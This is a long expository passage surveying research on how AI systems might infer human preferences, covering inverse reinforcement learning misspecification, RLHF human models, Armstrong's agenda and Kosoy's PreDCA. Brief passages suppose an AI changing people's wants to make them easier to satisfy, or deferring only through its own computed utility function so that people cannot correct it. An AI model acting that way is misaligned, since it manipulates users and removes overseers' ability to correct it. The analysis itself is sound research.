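People clearly distinguished goods that need each other from goods that don't. In the four scenarios like the wheels and frame, the wheels function's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.23 to 0.74 for the soda function. In the four scenarios like the soda, the soda function's correlations were 0.83 to 0.95, compared with 0.32 to 0.49 for the wheels function. The holiday function did worse, and the soda function predicted answers better than it did in two of the three scenarios like the holiday.

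These correlations are high, but some much cruder rules did about as well. "Take the bundle with more of the favourite good" reached 0.76 to 0.96 on the soda-type scenarios, and "copy the ratio he chose last time" reached 0.70 to 0.94 on the wheels-type ones. So the experiment doesn't show that people have anything like these value functions in their minds. Bergen and colleagues also told the model which type of relationship applied in each scenario, and did not try to explain how an observer knows that wheels need a frame. The human participants supplied that knowledge themselves.

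### Inferring one want from another

People also have wants that they never act on. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would very much prefer not to find one there. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would prefer the same. He argues that people can make such inferences because most wants serve other wants, so an AI that knows some of a person's wants could work out others.

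He proposes a formula in which the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her, minus perhaps 1 for the sore arm. If she thought she was already immune, the 15 would drop to zero.

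An ordinary reward function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated, but not that she values it because she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is a serious gap. An AI that assumed she valued vaccination for its own sake might book her another vaccination, and would miss that she would also like her coughing colleague to stay at home.

De Font-Reaulx's proposal would extend a written theory of mind to situations in which nobody has ever shown a preference, including unprecedented disasters. But it consists of an argument and a formula, and he reports no test of it. It also requires information about what Miriam believes about vaccines, and the AI has to identify her basic wants correctly, because errors there spread to everything it derives from them. If she had the injection only because her employer insisted, the AI would be wrong to infer that she fears flu. De Font-Reaulx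 also raises the case of someone who smokes in the false belief that it does little harm. He leaves open whether an AI should serve the want this person has or the one the person would have if better informed.

### Which errors matter

All of these models leave something out, so they don't fully match how people really choose. This mismatch is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches are harmless when data is unlimited, using two standards. The weaker standard only requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, while the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

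| Assumed model of the person | Harmless errors on the weaker standard | Harmless errors on the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | None | None |
| Follows the exponential formula | Any, as long as her most frequent action in each situation is always the best one | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

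As the table shows, uncertainty about β does little harm on its own, because doubling β and halving every value leaves the order of the smoker's preferences unchanged. The smoker is still a problem for the exponential formula. If the undiscounted −1 reflects what she really wants, her most frequent action is the worse one, and the formula fails even the weaker standard.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of these models can guarantee the right answer if the AI has the wrong discount rate or a wrong idea of how actions lead to outcomes. The result about discounting surprised them, because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. But their analysis only checks whether a reward function passes or fails, not how large the error is. They presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would give slightly wrong conclusions, and left this for later work. Two years later, they measured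 the size of the errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) and concluded that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first proved a discouraging theorem. It applies when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, a real person could exist who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and is most likely to do exactly what the AI observed. Yet the squared error in the AI's conclusion about what she wants would be more than half the largest possible.

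The proof works by giving this person a peculiar bias towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like that, and they prove a reassuring result for people who meet a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as a person's reward for chocolate goes up, she never switches from chocolate back to vanilla. If both the real person and the assumed model meet this condition, then

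average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch in choice probabilities

where c is a constant that depends on how strongly the condition holds. Under these conditions, halving the mismatch halves the ceiling on the error, so improving the written model is worth the effort.

Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and with people. In small grid worlds, simulated people were too short-sighted or too confident that their moves would work. In a game called Lunar Lander, simulated players underestimated how much power the craft needed. The researchers also collected attempts at the game from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI had to infer where these players were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and gradually shifted the AI's assumed model of them from a near-perfect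 pilot to this imitation. The AI's error shrank as its model improved. Small mismatches did not lead to large errors in any of the tests.

These results are encouraging, but the task was easy in one important respect. The AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data and the true planner would together determine it. They also measured errors in the reward itself, because a small error there can have large consequences when an AI acts in a new environment. They note that nobody can bound the damage without knowing something about that environment.

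The guarantee can also be very loose. For short-sightedness, they show that the mismatch is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × gap between the discount factors ÷ [(1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)]

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true factor of 0.98, this ceiling is 400. On the same scale, always taking one particular action differs from picking among the four at random by only about 1.4. The actual mismatch may well be small, as it was in the experiments, but the ceiling is too high to establish that in this case.

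Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing how the real person and the assumed model would behave *given the person's true wants*. Builders can measure how well a written model predicts people, but they can't measure this mismatch without already knowing what people want. If the smoker's true value for a cigarette is −1 and β is 2.7, the exponential formula predicts that she will accept about 6% of the time, but she accepts 90%. The mismatch is huge, so the ceiling on the error is high. But the AI would never detect the mismatch, because it can match her behaviour perfectly by setting the value to +0.82.

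Some evidence suggests that even a rough model of the right bias can greatly improve an AI's inferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. The AI's inferences were far worse when it assumed that these people merely followed the exponential formula. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better inferences than the exponential formula did. Even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than modelling none. For the smoker, this suggests that including temptation at all matters more than the exact value of k. Some researchers have tried to learn biases from data instead of writing them down, but this raises other problems.

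### The written model inside preference training

Developers of current AI systems also use a written model of the human, although they rarely describe it as a theory of mind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two examples of an AI's behaviour and say which they prefer, and the developers typically fit a reward function to the answers. To do this they need a formula that connects rewards to answers. The usual one is

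P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total reward of first − total reward of second)))

This is the smoker's formula again, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. It assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Other researchers think people judge the quality of the decisions, so they replace the total with the clip's regret, the gap between the actions taken and the best ones available. For example, a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket is better than a clip of someone buying a losing one under the adding-up model, but the two are equally bad under the regret model because both show the same poor decision.

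In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that both models omit what people believe about the AI's abilities. Suppose a labeller compares a car taking a short road along a cliff with a car taking a long detour. If she assumes the car drives perfectly, she prefers the cliff road. A car that learns from her answer but drives imperfectly may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues therefore propose a formula in which the labeller judges each action by how she imagines the car will drive afterwards.

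They prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can reduce the AI's performance in a simplified setting, where the labels contain no random error and the trained AI follows all of them. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the AI loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 100 times δ.

One simulation used a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The AI sometimes moved at random, and the simulated labeller had a correct or incorrect belief about how often. When the AI moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.36 with a labeller who knew this and −8.45 with one who assumed it never did. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four error rates, but at a rate of 10%, the AI did better with a labeller who thought it made no errors (3.11) than with one who knew the true rate (1.47).

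In their human study, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The researchers had 46 people in each group after removing inattentive participants. Those who had seen the crashes leaned slightly more towards the cautious drives than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The study shows that beliefs about the car can shift people's answers, but it gives little evidence of how much ordinary labellers' beliefs distort theirs.

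Most of this research tries to make the written model fit people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model. Their participants learned a delivery game in which each move costs a point, each coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared pairs of routes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering their answers:

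- **Showing the numbers.** With about 40 people per group, displaying each route's total reward or regret moved answers significantly towards the corresponding model. This isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward function in advance.
- **Training.** With ten people per group, teaching participants to calculate one of the two quantities also worked for both. When they moved on to a new game, the effect lasted for total reward but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out.
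- **Rewording the question.** With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

The interventions usually led to better reward functions, except when people were trained to judge by total reward. These people followed the model closely, but the reward function learned from their answers was comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the reward being hard to identify from comparisons of total reward, a problem that can remain even when the written model is correct.

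These findings apply less directly to today's chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most preference training for language models compares single responses, where the rival models largely coincide. This training still assumes that answers reflect the labeller's own preferences plus some random error, and they cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they thought their answers would shape an AI. Steering also works only where developers control the question, as when they train labellers to compare routes in a certain way. They can't train the public to reveal its true preferences through everyday behaviour such as smoking.

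### Moravec's paradox and the cat pictures

Armstrong's general reason for expecting the explicit route to be hard is Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find effortless, such as seeing or walking, are often the hardest to program into a machine. He applies this to theory of mind, which people use without being able to state it explicitly.

One of Armstrong's readers called this the weakest part of the argument. People also recognise cats instinctively and can't say how, so the same reasoning implies that someone must deliberately build cat recognition into a machine. Yet general learning methods recognise cats very well, and hand-coded solutions tend to do worse. Armstrong replied that he could believe the methods used for cat pictures might also work for theory of mind, given the right training data, but that this would not solve the problem that human preferences are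 underdefined.

The reader is right to object to the idea that someone has to write the whole capacity down. The models in this section also support that objection. Each covers only a few shops on a grid or two kinds of goods, and even then the researchers had to supply facts that every participant already knew. It seems unlikely that anyone could extend these models by hand to all of human life.

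But cat detectors typically learn from pictures that people have labelled, so the objection doesn't remove the need for labelled information. De Font-Reaulx adds a practical worry, citing Jara-Ettinger's observation that statistical approaches to machine theory of mind need very large amounts of data. Photographs of cats are plentiful, but many human situations are too personal for other people's behaviour to be a reliable guide, and some have never happened before.

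Armstrong's point that preferences are underdefined also still applies. People agree about nearly every picture of a cat, so a network can learn from their judgments what a cat looks like. They may not agree about whether the smoker's preference is the one she has today or the one she had a month ago, and if they don't, a learning method can't get the answer from their judgments.

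## What does it mean to point to a capacity inside the human mind?

Builders who take the pointing route have to say which part of a person judges other people, precisely enough for a machine to find it. A complete scan of someone's brain would not be enough, because the builders would still have to work out what each part is for.

### Three levels of knowledge

In 2020, Armstrong distinguished three levels of knowledge of an agent, drawing on system identification, the engineering field that builds models of systems from measurements. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy, which tells an observer what the agent will do in any situation but not how it arrives at that action. *White-box* knowledge also includes the algorithm, so the observer can follow every step and see which component passes its results to which. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds what each component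 does or means, such as "this one holds beliefs" or "this one selects actions".

One of Armstrong's readers compared the levels to ways of receiving a computer program. With a black box, you can run the program but not read its code. With a white box, you can read the code, but all the names in it are random strings. With a structured white box, you can read the code and the names are well chosen.

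Observers cannot deduce a higher level from a lower one alone. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour. For example, adding a step that does nothing changes the algorithm but not the behaviour. Armstrong thinks a preference for simple algorithms deals with this problem quite well. It works much less well for attaching meanings to the algorithm's parts.

Suppose a diagram of an agent shows one component for beliefs and one for preferences, both feeding a third that selects actions. If someone erases the labels, an observer can swap "beliefs" and "preferences" when putting them back without contradicting anything in the diagram. The observer can also redraw the boundaries so that "beliefs" and "preferences" are just wires and the action selector contains everything else. This description is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the real boundaries lie. It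 is also nearly the same as the indifferent pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, in which the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward is.

People can exclude such descriptions by saying more about what preferences are like. For example, preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so a new observation should have less effect on the component that holds them. Armstrong also suggests that large personal crises accompany sudden changes in preferences. People have to supply these assumptions because observation alone provides at most white-box knowledge. Armstrong doesn't know how many assumptions they would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few are enough for an algorithm to divide a brain into plausible components, while in his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even very many examples don't separate them.

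One reader thought the optimistic scenario likely because dividing a system into sensible parts usually makes it easier to describe. For example, hockey teams switch sides for the second period. An observer who treats each team's aim as a separate part of the description has to change very little to account for the switch, and an AI should find the idea of an aim useful for the same reason. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most may not be the one that isolates preferences, and that a human theory of mind makes some divisions look simpler than they are. But he agreed that an AI might arrive at the human division and that researchers should test this.

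### What does Alice want?

Armstrong's *Poker example*, which Xavier O'Rourke devised, shows what an observer gains by seeing inside an agent. Alice is playing the last round of a poker game against Bob. She has four tens, and only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has raised the stakes and played this hand very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and give up the hand.

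Alice may judge by the odds and expect to win, or judge by Bob's confidence and expect to lose. She may want the money, but she may also be attracted to Bob and think he will be more receptive to her later in the evening if she lets him win.

| | Expects to win | Expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants money** | Calls | Folds |
| **Wants Bob** | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, she either wants money and expects to win, or wants Bob to win and expects to lose. Her choice rules out two of the four combinations of motive and belief, but we can't tell from it which motive or which belief she has.

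Armstrong argues that watching her for the rest of the evening might not reveal what she wants. A woman who mainly wants money might still go home with Bob as a consolation prize, and one who wants Bob might have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy his final victory more. Asking her might not settle the question either, because people have strong reasons to lie about both attraction and poker strategy.

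In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepted that Alice's wider behaviour would normally show whether she wants money or Bob. She might confide in a close friend, or catch a glimpse of Bob's cards and react. But an observer relies on human assumptions about other humans to interpret these clues. Without those assumptions, the theorem still applies. For every Alice who wants money, there is a possible agent who wants Bob and behaves identically in all situations. Armstrong says that such an agent isn't human according to people's models of what humans are like.

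*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* then looks inside Alice by imagining her as a short program. The program calculates

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

where h₁ measures how good her cards are against a random hand, h₂ depends on how Bob is behaving, and a sets how much weight each gets. Alice can see seven cards, so Bob has one of 990 possible pairs, and h₁ is 989/990, or about 0.999. Suppose that Bob's confidence makes h₂ equal to 0.2. One version of the program calls when P is above 0.5, and another calls when P is below 0.5.

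| Weight | Rule | P | Action | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | Call if P > 0.5 | 0.999 | Calls | Wants money, expects to win |
| a = 0 | Call if P < 0.5 | 0.2 | Calls | Wants Bob, expects to lose |
| a = 0 | Call if P > 0.5 | 0.2 | Folds | Wants money, expects to lose |
| a = 1 | Call if P < 0.5 | 0.999 | Folds | Wants Bob, expects to win |

The first two programs do the same thing in this hand, but someone who can read them would attribute different wants to them. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns what an observer can conclude from behaviour.

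Armstrong warns that these interpretations depend on what h₁ and h₂ mean. The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear, because it rises with the quality of Alice's cards. But Alice may think Bob is a bluffer whose confidence signals a poor hand. In that case, a low h₂ means that she expects to win, and the program in the third row folds in order to lose, which is the opposite motive for the same code. More detail about h₂ would help settle its meaning. It more likely estimates Alice's chances if it is corrected in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or if it also takes Alice's cards into account and rises when they are better.

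Armstrong's second example comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right word. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin". Alice's program contains a map of how closely Bob associates words, but the map wrongly puts "New York" closest to "aquatic" and gets worse with every round. If the map belongs to a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it makes more sense to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing than that she is trying to lose. The meaning of a component thus depends on what it is connected to, so labelling one may require knowing a lot about the others.

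### A person's preferences or an observer's judgement

The builders also have to decide what to point to. They could point to the preferences in the mind of the person the AI is supposed to help, or to the machinery that people use to judge one another, which Armstrong calls the empathy module.

Armstrong's early work did not sharply separate defining the human theory of mind from pointing to it. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* proposes looking for "model fragments", the brief thoughts with which people assess themselves and others, such as "I want chocolate now", "I'm irrational around them" or "she's angry". An AI could read these fragments directly. It could also look for regret and surprise, which show that events did not match what the person's model led her to expect, or treat certain statements as roughly true, such as what a sober, relaxed person tells an impersonal computer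 in confidence. Only direct reading can distinguish two people who behave identically, because the other two methods rely on behaviour. Those methods also require human judgement about what counts as regret or which statements to trust.

In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong chose to point to the person's own preferences. The agenda's basic unit is the *partial preference*, a judgement inside one of a person's limited mental models that one situation is better than another. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong gives the example of someone going to the cinema who would rather bring a friend. The mental model contains the film, the person and the presence or absence of the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. Armstrong argues that people's choices and statements can both misrepresent what they want, but that a person who knows she is lying has a mental model that differs from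 what she says. He therefore locates her preference in the model.

At any moment, people are thinking about very few of the things they care about. The agenda therefore includes the judgements a person would make if someone asked her a short, simple question. The question has to be short because a long conversation could give her new preferences. Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly she holds it, and a separate process combines them into one utility function. Her preferences about her preferences ("I want to be more generous") can raise or lower the weights of the others. Armstrong considers finding the partial preferences the most important part of the project, although people tend to have stronger opinions about how to combine them.

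This definition gets around the theorem because mental models are part of how the brain works, not part of behaviour. But Armstrong acknowledges that treating them as preferences is a normative assumption. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”*, which is very sympathetic to the project, describes the context of a partial preference as "supposedly" the model the person was using at the time. That qualifier is warranted because an AI would have to establish which model that was.

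"Better" and "worse" may also not capture enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be compared on one scale. Someone who calls a remark cruel does more than rank it below a kind one. If this is right, an AI that found every partial preference would still have an incomplete account of what the person cares about.

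In 2018, Armstrong argued for teaching an AI how people work out one another's wants, rather than what a particular person wants. An AI that learned this method could apply it to Kate, Harry and anyone else, whereas one that learned only what Kate wants would know nothing about what Harry wants. Armstrong also thought that the method is part of the definition of human values. In his view, people's models of one another's values exist in the world for an AI to learn, but human values themselves don't.

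The method would cover more people but be less direct. Kate's partial preferences include things she has never told anyone, while Harry's empathy module has to work from what he can observe. The result also depends on whose module the builders copy when observers disagree, as they might about the smoker who is trying to quit.

### Does this firing pattern mean "rabbit"?

For either target, the builders need to know what the activity inside a brain is about. Armstrong proposes an empirical test in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. An internal variable X is a symbol for something in the outside world, x, if knowing X lets one predict x well. The claim that X is a symbol for x always applies to a particular set of environments, because X may predict x well in one environment but not in another.

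In the interview, he applies the test to a pattern of neural firing that might stand for rabbits. Researchers would check whether the pattern predicts that a rabbit is nearby, or that the person is about to start talking about rabbits. If someone claims that a pattern means hunger but it appears only when the person is having sex, the claim is wrong.

One way to measure success is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about x. Suppose that a rabbit is present on 10% of occasions, and that the pattern appears on 90% of those occasions and 5% of the others. Without the pattern, an observer has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a rabbit is there. With it, the average falls to 0.20 bits, so the pattern removes a little over half of the uncertainty. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

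The test can't separate things that always occur together. If a neural network learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs, its output stands equally well for "cat" and "black" until someone shows it a white cat. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about a speaker of an unknown language who says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Armstrong replies that if the speaker would never meet a situation that distinguishes the two, they are synonyms for practical purposes. Researchers might also check whether patterns that stand for "part" and "undetached" appear at the same time.

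A symbol can also stop working when circumstances change. The current in a thermostat's wire follows the room temperature until someone leaves the thermometer in the sun. A person in charge of the thermometer would move it into the shade, so her estimate stays accurate in more environments, though a clever enough adversary could fool her too.

One critic objected that the test presupposes what needs explaining. People understand what a cup is by using cups long before they learn the word, and the critic doubted that this understanding consists of variables that someone could pick out and label. This matters less if the aim is only to build a useful AI, since a pattern that reliably predicts cups is useful whatever understanding consists of. But if the brain doesn't contain reasonably distinct patterns of this kind, researchers will have nothing to test.

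The test works much better for rabbits than for preferences. Researchers can check whether there is a rabbit in the room, but they can't check in the same way whether a person prefers one outcome to another. They can only compare the pattern with what she chooses, says and feels, and someone has to interpret all of these. A person who is afraid of flying, and wishes she weren't, has a pattern in her brain that marks flying as bad. The test might show that the pattern concerns flying, but not whether an AI should count it as a preference. Armstrong acknowledges in his agenda that such cases are tricky, and he takes into account the person's attitude to her own fear.

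### The objections of 2018

Armstrong defends pointing in most detail in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where he replies to a persistent critic. The critic mainly objected that Armstrong's own theorem ruled out his plan, because if researchers can't infer what Kate wants from behaviour, they can't infer how Harry works out what she wants either. Armstrong had already conceded that the second problem was no easier than the first. He answered that researchers can solve both if they look inside the brain, as they can with Alice's two programs, and assume that the judgements they find there correspond to preferences.

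This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't solve the problem of labels. The critic found Armstrong's definition usefully specific, but pointed out that nobody has rigorously defined "my models" or the tags that mark things in them as good or bad. Knowing every detail of a brain would still give us only white-box knowledge, without the labels.

Another participant suggested that people probably model one another by simulation. In that case, the only assumption to extract would be something like "humans are humans", which the participant thought would not help Armstrong much. An AI with a different kind of mind can't simulate people this way, so its builders might have to copy a large part of a human mind to get the capacity to judge others.

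The critic also worried that an AI would copy people's mistakes. Suppose Harry thinks Kate wants a promotion, but on reflection he would realise that she wants to leave the company. An AI that copies his current judgement will help her get the wrong thing. To avoid this, it would have to know how Harry's thinking is limited. Armstrong asked what it meant to say Kate "actually" wants something else. The critic suggested a rough definition: what an observer would conclude she wants, given a lot more time and information.

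Armstrong shared the fear that an AI might fix people's current preferences in place and prevent moral progress. He proposed including people's preferences about their preferences, along with broad ideals such as wanting everyone to have a happy and worthwhile life. These could outweigh narrower preferences. He was reluctant to discard the outweighed preferences completely, because he didn't know where making a habit of it would lead. His proposal helps more with a person's mistakes about her own values than with Harry's mistake about Kate, which is a wrong belief about someone else.

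Another participant proposed a more direct solution, which was to extract the procedure Harry uses and let it run for a long time. It might then reach the conclusion that Harry would reach on reflection, which is an advantage of pointing to the machinery instead of its current verdicts. But a procedure that runs for far longer than any human thinks is no longer working under the conditions in which people have found it reliable.

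The next objections concerned how the AI's circumstances differ from a person's. A person's mental models describe her own surroundings, so an AI that copied them would act as if it were in those surroundings. If she has false beliefs about engineering, it might copy those too. An AI that considers far more possible actions than she would is also more likely to find strange cases where her models give bad answers. And her models work together with her senses, reflexes, tools and social surroundings, most of which the AI would replace.

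Armstrong answered with the example of someone who believes that she should help a drowning person if she easily can. "Someone", "drowning" and "help" are vague labels for complex categories, and the AI first has to work out what they refer to. It can then treat her preference as strong in typical cases and weaker in odd ones. Armstrong expected her preference to consist of two simpler ones, that the drowning person should be helped and that she should get the credit. An AI that understood this would try to help her make the rescue, and would rescue the person itself if she couldn't, perhaps with technology she had never heard of.

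The example makes it plausible that an AI could separate a person's aims from her limited ideas about how to achieve them. However, it is an easy case, because nearly everyone agrees about drowning and the aim is still clear when the technology changes. It offers less guidance on situations the person's categories don't fit. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of a new kind of human bred to want very strongly to be slaves, although they don't particularly enjoy it. He thinks people don't have settled preferences about situations like this, and that an AI should be wary of creating such situations.

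Finally, the critic noted that a brain contains models of other people. If Harry imagines what Kate wants, his brain holds a simple model of Kate, including the preferences he thinks she has. An AI that searched his brain for judgements of "better" and "worse" might find the ones he attributes to Kate and mistake them for his own. Armstrong said little about this, except that he expected his work on the meaning of symbols to help a bit. The Codenames example suggests how it might. If a judgement belongs to a larger model that becomes active whenever Harry thinks about Kate, it is probably part of his picture of her. But that picture may also affect what Harry himself wants, especially if he loves her, so it may be hard to fully separate his preferences from those he attributes to her.

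The critic also thought the plan would need much better brain science than anyone had, and Armstrong admitted he might have been glib about neuroscience. Even so, the critic concluded that the plan seemed, at the time, the most promising approach to learning human values.

### Preferences as an onlooker's summary

All these objections assume that preferences are somewhere in the brain. One reader of Armstrong's account of the three levels questioned this. Suppose the brain contains quantities a, b, c and d, and a person's preferences are some function of them, f(a, b, c, d). It may be that only observers calculate f, and the brain never does. In that case, even a complete and correctly labelled diagram of the brain would have no component labelled "preferences".

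Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but he thought they might still turn out to be a natural way of dividing the agent up, once people had put some effort into defining them.

A similar proposal holds that desires are real, because physical states count as desires when they play the right role. A reader responded that the inside of a device isn't always enough to show what that role is, and gave the example of a simple thermostat. Its metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. The same spring and switch warm the room if they control a heater and cool it if they control an air conditioner, so nobody can tell which goal to attribute to the thermostat without following the wires out of the box. The reader thought that human desires also depend on what a brain is connected to. The author replied that the simplest systems refer only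 to their own sensory states, but that human desires are about outside things, since assuming so better explains how the brain works and how people behave.

The reader asked for whom it would be a better explanation. An observer that could predict people perfectly from the laws of physics would not need to attribute wants or beliefs to them. The reader would want to tell such an observer to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality", meaning the standards people use to attribute beliefs and wants.

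If preferences are an onlooker's summary, an AI that searches Kate's brain for them has a serious problem. An AI that points to the machinery of judgement has less of a problem, because that machinery is in the onlookers' brains. If Harry calculates f when he watches Kate, then f exists in Harry. Another participant made nearly the same point by asking whether the function was just a labelled model in the onlookers' heads. The objection therefore favours the empathy module as a target. But it doesn't make the module any easier to find, and Harry may calculate f using many processes that he also uses for other things.

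### Locating the user without opening the brain

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a way to point to a person without labelling any part of the brain. Her proposal, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), treats a person as a program running somewhere in the world. The AI would find that program by its causal relationship to the AI itself.

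It relies on a theory that Kosoy calls infra-Bayesian physicalism, which is meant to provide two tools. Given a hypothesis about the universe, the first tool determines which programs are running in it. Given a program, the second determines whether it is an agent and what utility function it has. The AI then proceeds in three steps:

1. It looks for its *precursors*, which are agents that could have acted in such a way that the AI would never have existed. A programmer who could have abandoned the project is a precursor.
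2. It classifies the precursors. If a hypothesis implies that the AI owes its existence to something hostile, such as an agent that is running a simulation to deceive it, the AI discards the hypothesis. Among the precursors that remain, it identifies the humans.
3. It combines the utility functions of these humans and acts on the result.

Kosoy also suggested that the AI could identify its user as roughly the precursor causally closest to it, where a precursor is anyone who could have prevented its creation. The user sees nearly everything the AI displays, so the AI's actions and the user's observations have very high mutual information. The user's actions also reach the AI sooner than other people's.

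This method makes little use of brain science, although Kosoy thought a very rough model based on neuroscience might help to classify the precursors. It also addresses the problem of an AI changing people's wants to make them easier to satisfy. According to Kosoy, only people as they were before the AI modified them count as precursors, so the AI would gain nothing by changing them.

Besides finding the person, the AI must work out what the person wants. Kosoy's theory defines this explicitly. For each candidate utility function, it uses the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as the agent does. If this probability is very low, the agent is good at pursuing that function. One of Armstrong's readers similarly suggested that people's actions should serve their supposed wants much better than random actions would. Under both proposals, a function that rewards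 exactly what a person does would score extremely well, so Kosoy's definition also needs a way to penalise contrived functions.

People who act against their own wishes remain a problem too. A smoker trying to quit is much better than a random agent at obtaining cigarettes. Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and that the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. An arbitrary choice might do little harm if the candidate utility functions are similar, but for the smoker it could decide whether the AI buys her cigarettes or helps her stop.

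Kosoy named several weaknesses herself. The definition of a precursor may have major gaps. For example, if a hypothesis already implies that a certain programmer creates the AI, asking what would happen if she didn't leads to a contradiction, so the definition needs a repair. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier. Once the AI was confident that it had identified the right people, it would defer to them only as far as required by the utility function it had calculated for them. If that function was wrong, they might not be able to correct it.

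*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which came out of a research training programme in 2022, keeps what it considers the core of Kosoy's idea but drops much of the mathematics. It assumes that an AI has already learned a detailed model of the world. It proposes identifying human values inside that model, then using inverse reinforcement learning to direct the AI's choices. Builders can inspect an AI's model more easily than a living brain, but they would still have to find the part that represents the right people and assume a planner that connects those people's behaviour to their values.

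## What can neuroscience point to so far?

Armstrong expected an AI to need fewer labels if people could mark parts of the brain by function, for example as a pleasure centre. Neuroscientists can already supply some labels like these. They have found regions that become more active when people think about other minds, single neurons whose firing depends on what someone else believes, and cells that respond when things turn out better than expected. How much this helps depends on how precise the labels are and whether anyone can work out how a labelled part produces its judgements.

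### Regions that respond to other people's beliefs

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. To find regions involved in theory of mind, researchers often have people read two kinds of story in the scanner. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes a version with ten stories about a character with a false belief, and others about a photograph, map or sign that is out of date. Participants see each story for 15 seconds, then have 6 seconds to decide whether a statement about it is true. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of something that no longer matches the world, but only the belief stories involve a mind, so a region that is more active during them is probably involved in thinking about minds.

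Activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), an area above and behind the ear, changes when people think about what others believe, according to studies cited in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2021), including one by Saxe and Kanwisher (2003). *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* pools many imaging experiments and finds consistent activity there too, as well as in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies towards the front of the brain where the two hemispheres meet, and in several other places. The result for the left TPJ draws on 26 experiments and the one for the prefrontal region on 22, so we can be fairly confident that both take part when people represent beliefs.

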